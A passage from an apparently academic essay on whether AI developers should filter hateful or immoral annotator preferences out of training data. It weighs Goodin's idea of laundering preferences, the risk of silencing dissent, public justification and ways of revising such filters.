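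This argument helps those who favour a filter, since critics can't accuse them of adding moral judgements to a procedure that had none. It doesn't show that every judgement is equally legitimate. Tasioulas complains that corporate, bureaucratic and political elites now decide which values go into AI systems, largely without democratic control. Goodin faced a similar problem, and wanted officials who launder citizens' preferences to have enough freedom to overrule mistaken demands, but not enough to escape the citizens' control. He thinks it is enough that voters can judge these officials afterwards, provided the people they overruled will later be grateful. Neither condition holds when a company's staff filter out a committed racist's preferences, because the racist will not be grateful and users can't vote the staff out of office.

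### Excluding dissent and counting hatred

A filter against immoral preferences can silence people who are right. Suppose developers in a conservative country consider it immoral to help same-sex couples adopt, and remove every label that favours doing so. If support grows from 10% of annotators to 60%, the filtered data will still show none, so the filter hides the evidence that might have led someone to correct the mistake.

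An output constraint can be just as mistaken as an input filter, but the aggregate still shows what people want, so anyone with access to the data can see how often the constraint overrides their preferences. Developers who prefer an input filter can get the same benefit by keeping the removed labels in a separate record. Goodin would have little reason to object, because he thinks people may hold and even voice degrading preferences as long as decision-making institutions give those preferences no official recognition.

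Counting hateful preferences does more immediate harm. The 50 people shut out of the swimming pool lose access now, even if the town later admits its mistake. This harm is most serious when the result would badly hurt particular people, which designers can often prevent with a constraint. When a preference only expresses an unpopular view, wrongly excluding it is the greater danger. For instance, a broad filter against hatred of a religion's followers could also remove the views of people who left that religion and criticise how it treats women.

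Public reasons give some protection against wrongful exclusion. Baum and Slavkovik want people to be able to trace a system's decisions to explicit moral justifications and challenge them. If developers publish the reason for each kind of exclusion, critics can check whether they apply it consistently. Neuman proposes testing a principle by swapping the identities and relative numbers of the groups involved and seeing whether it remains defensible. Developers who remove contempt for immigrants but keep contempt for the rural poor would have to explain the difference. The test is much weaker against a prejudice that nearly everyone shares. In the conservative country, most people might accept "it offends decency" as a good public reason and apply it consistently.

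If a filter misclassifies annotators' justified resentment as malice, a right of appeal could help them, but only if they knew that the filter had removed their labels and why. Developers who pool labels anonymously can't tell them. Someone who didn't write the filter should hear the appeal, because the people who wrote it may repeat their original mistake.

Allowing the filter to be revised is the most important safeguard against excluding dissent, but also the most dangerous for minorities. If the people whose preferences are excluded have no say in revisions, the filter can become self-perpetuating, like the voting rule that admitted only group A. If they do have a say, a hostile majority may use the revision process to remove minorities' protection. Goodin notes that constitutional rights face the same threat because majorities can amend constitutions, and he finds it encouraging that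 unpopular rights have led to so few serious demands for repeal. His evidence comes from countries with courts and established constitutions, so it is a weak guide to what would happen to a company's rules.

Designers could make some revisions harder than others. Removing a protection against serious harm, such as a rule against the chatbot insulting immigrants, might require a two-thirds majority and a year's delay. Readmitting an excluded opinion, such as the view that the chatbot should help same-sex couples adopt, might need only a simple majority. Opponents of these adoptions might reply that they seriously harm children, so the stricter requirements should apply there too. The designers would have to answer them in public, with evidence about how the children fare.
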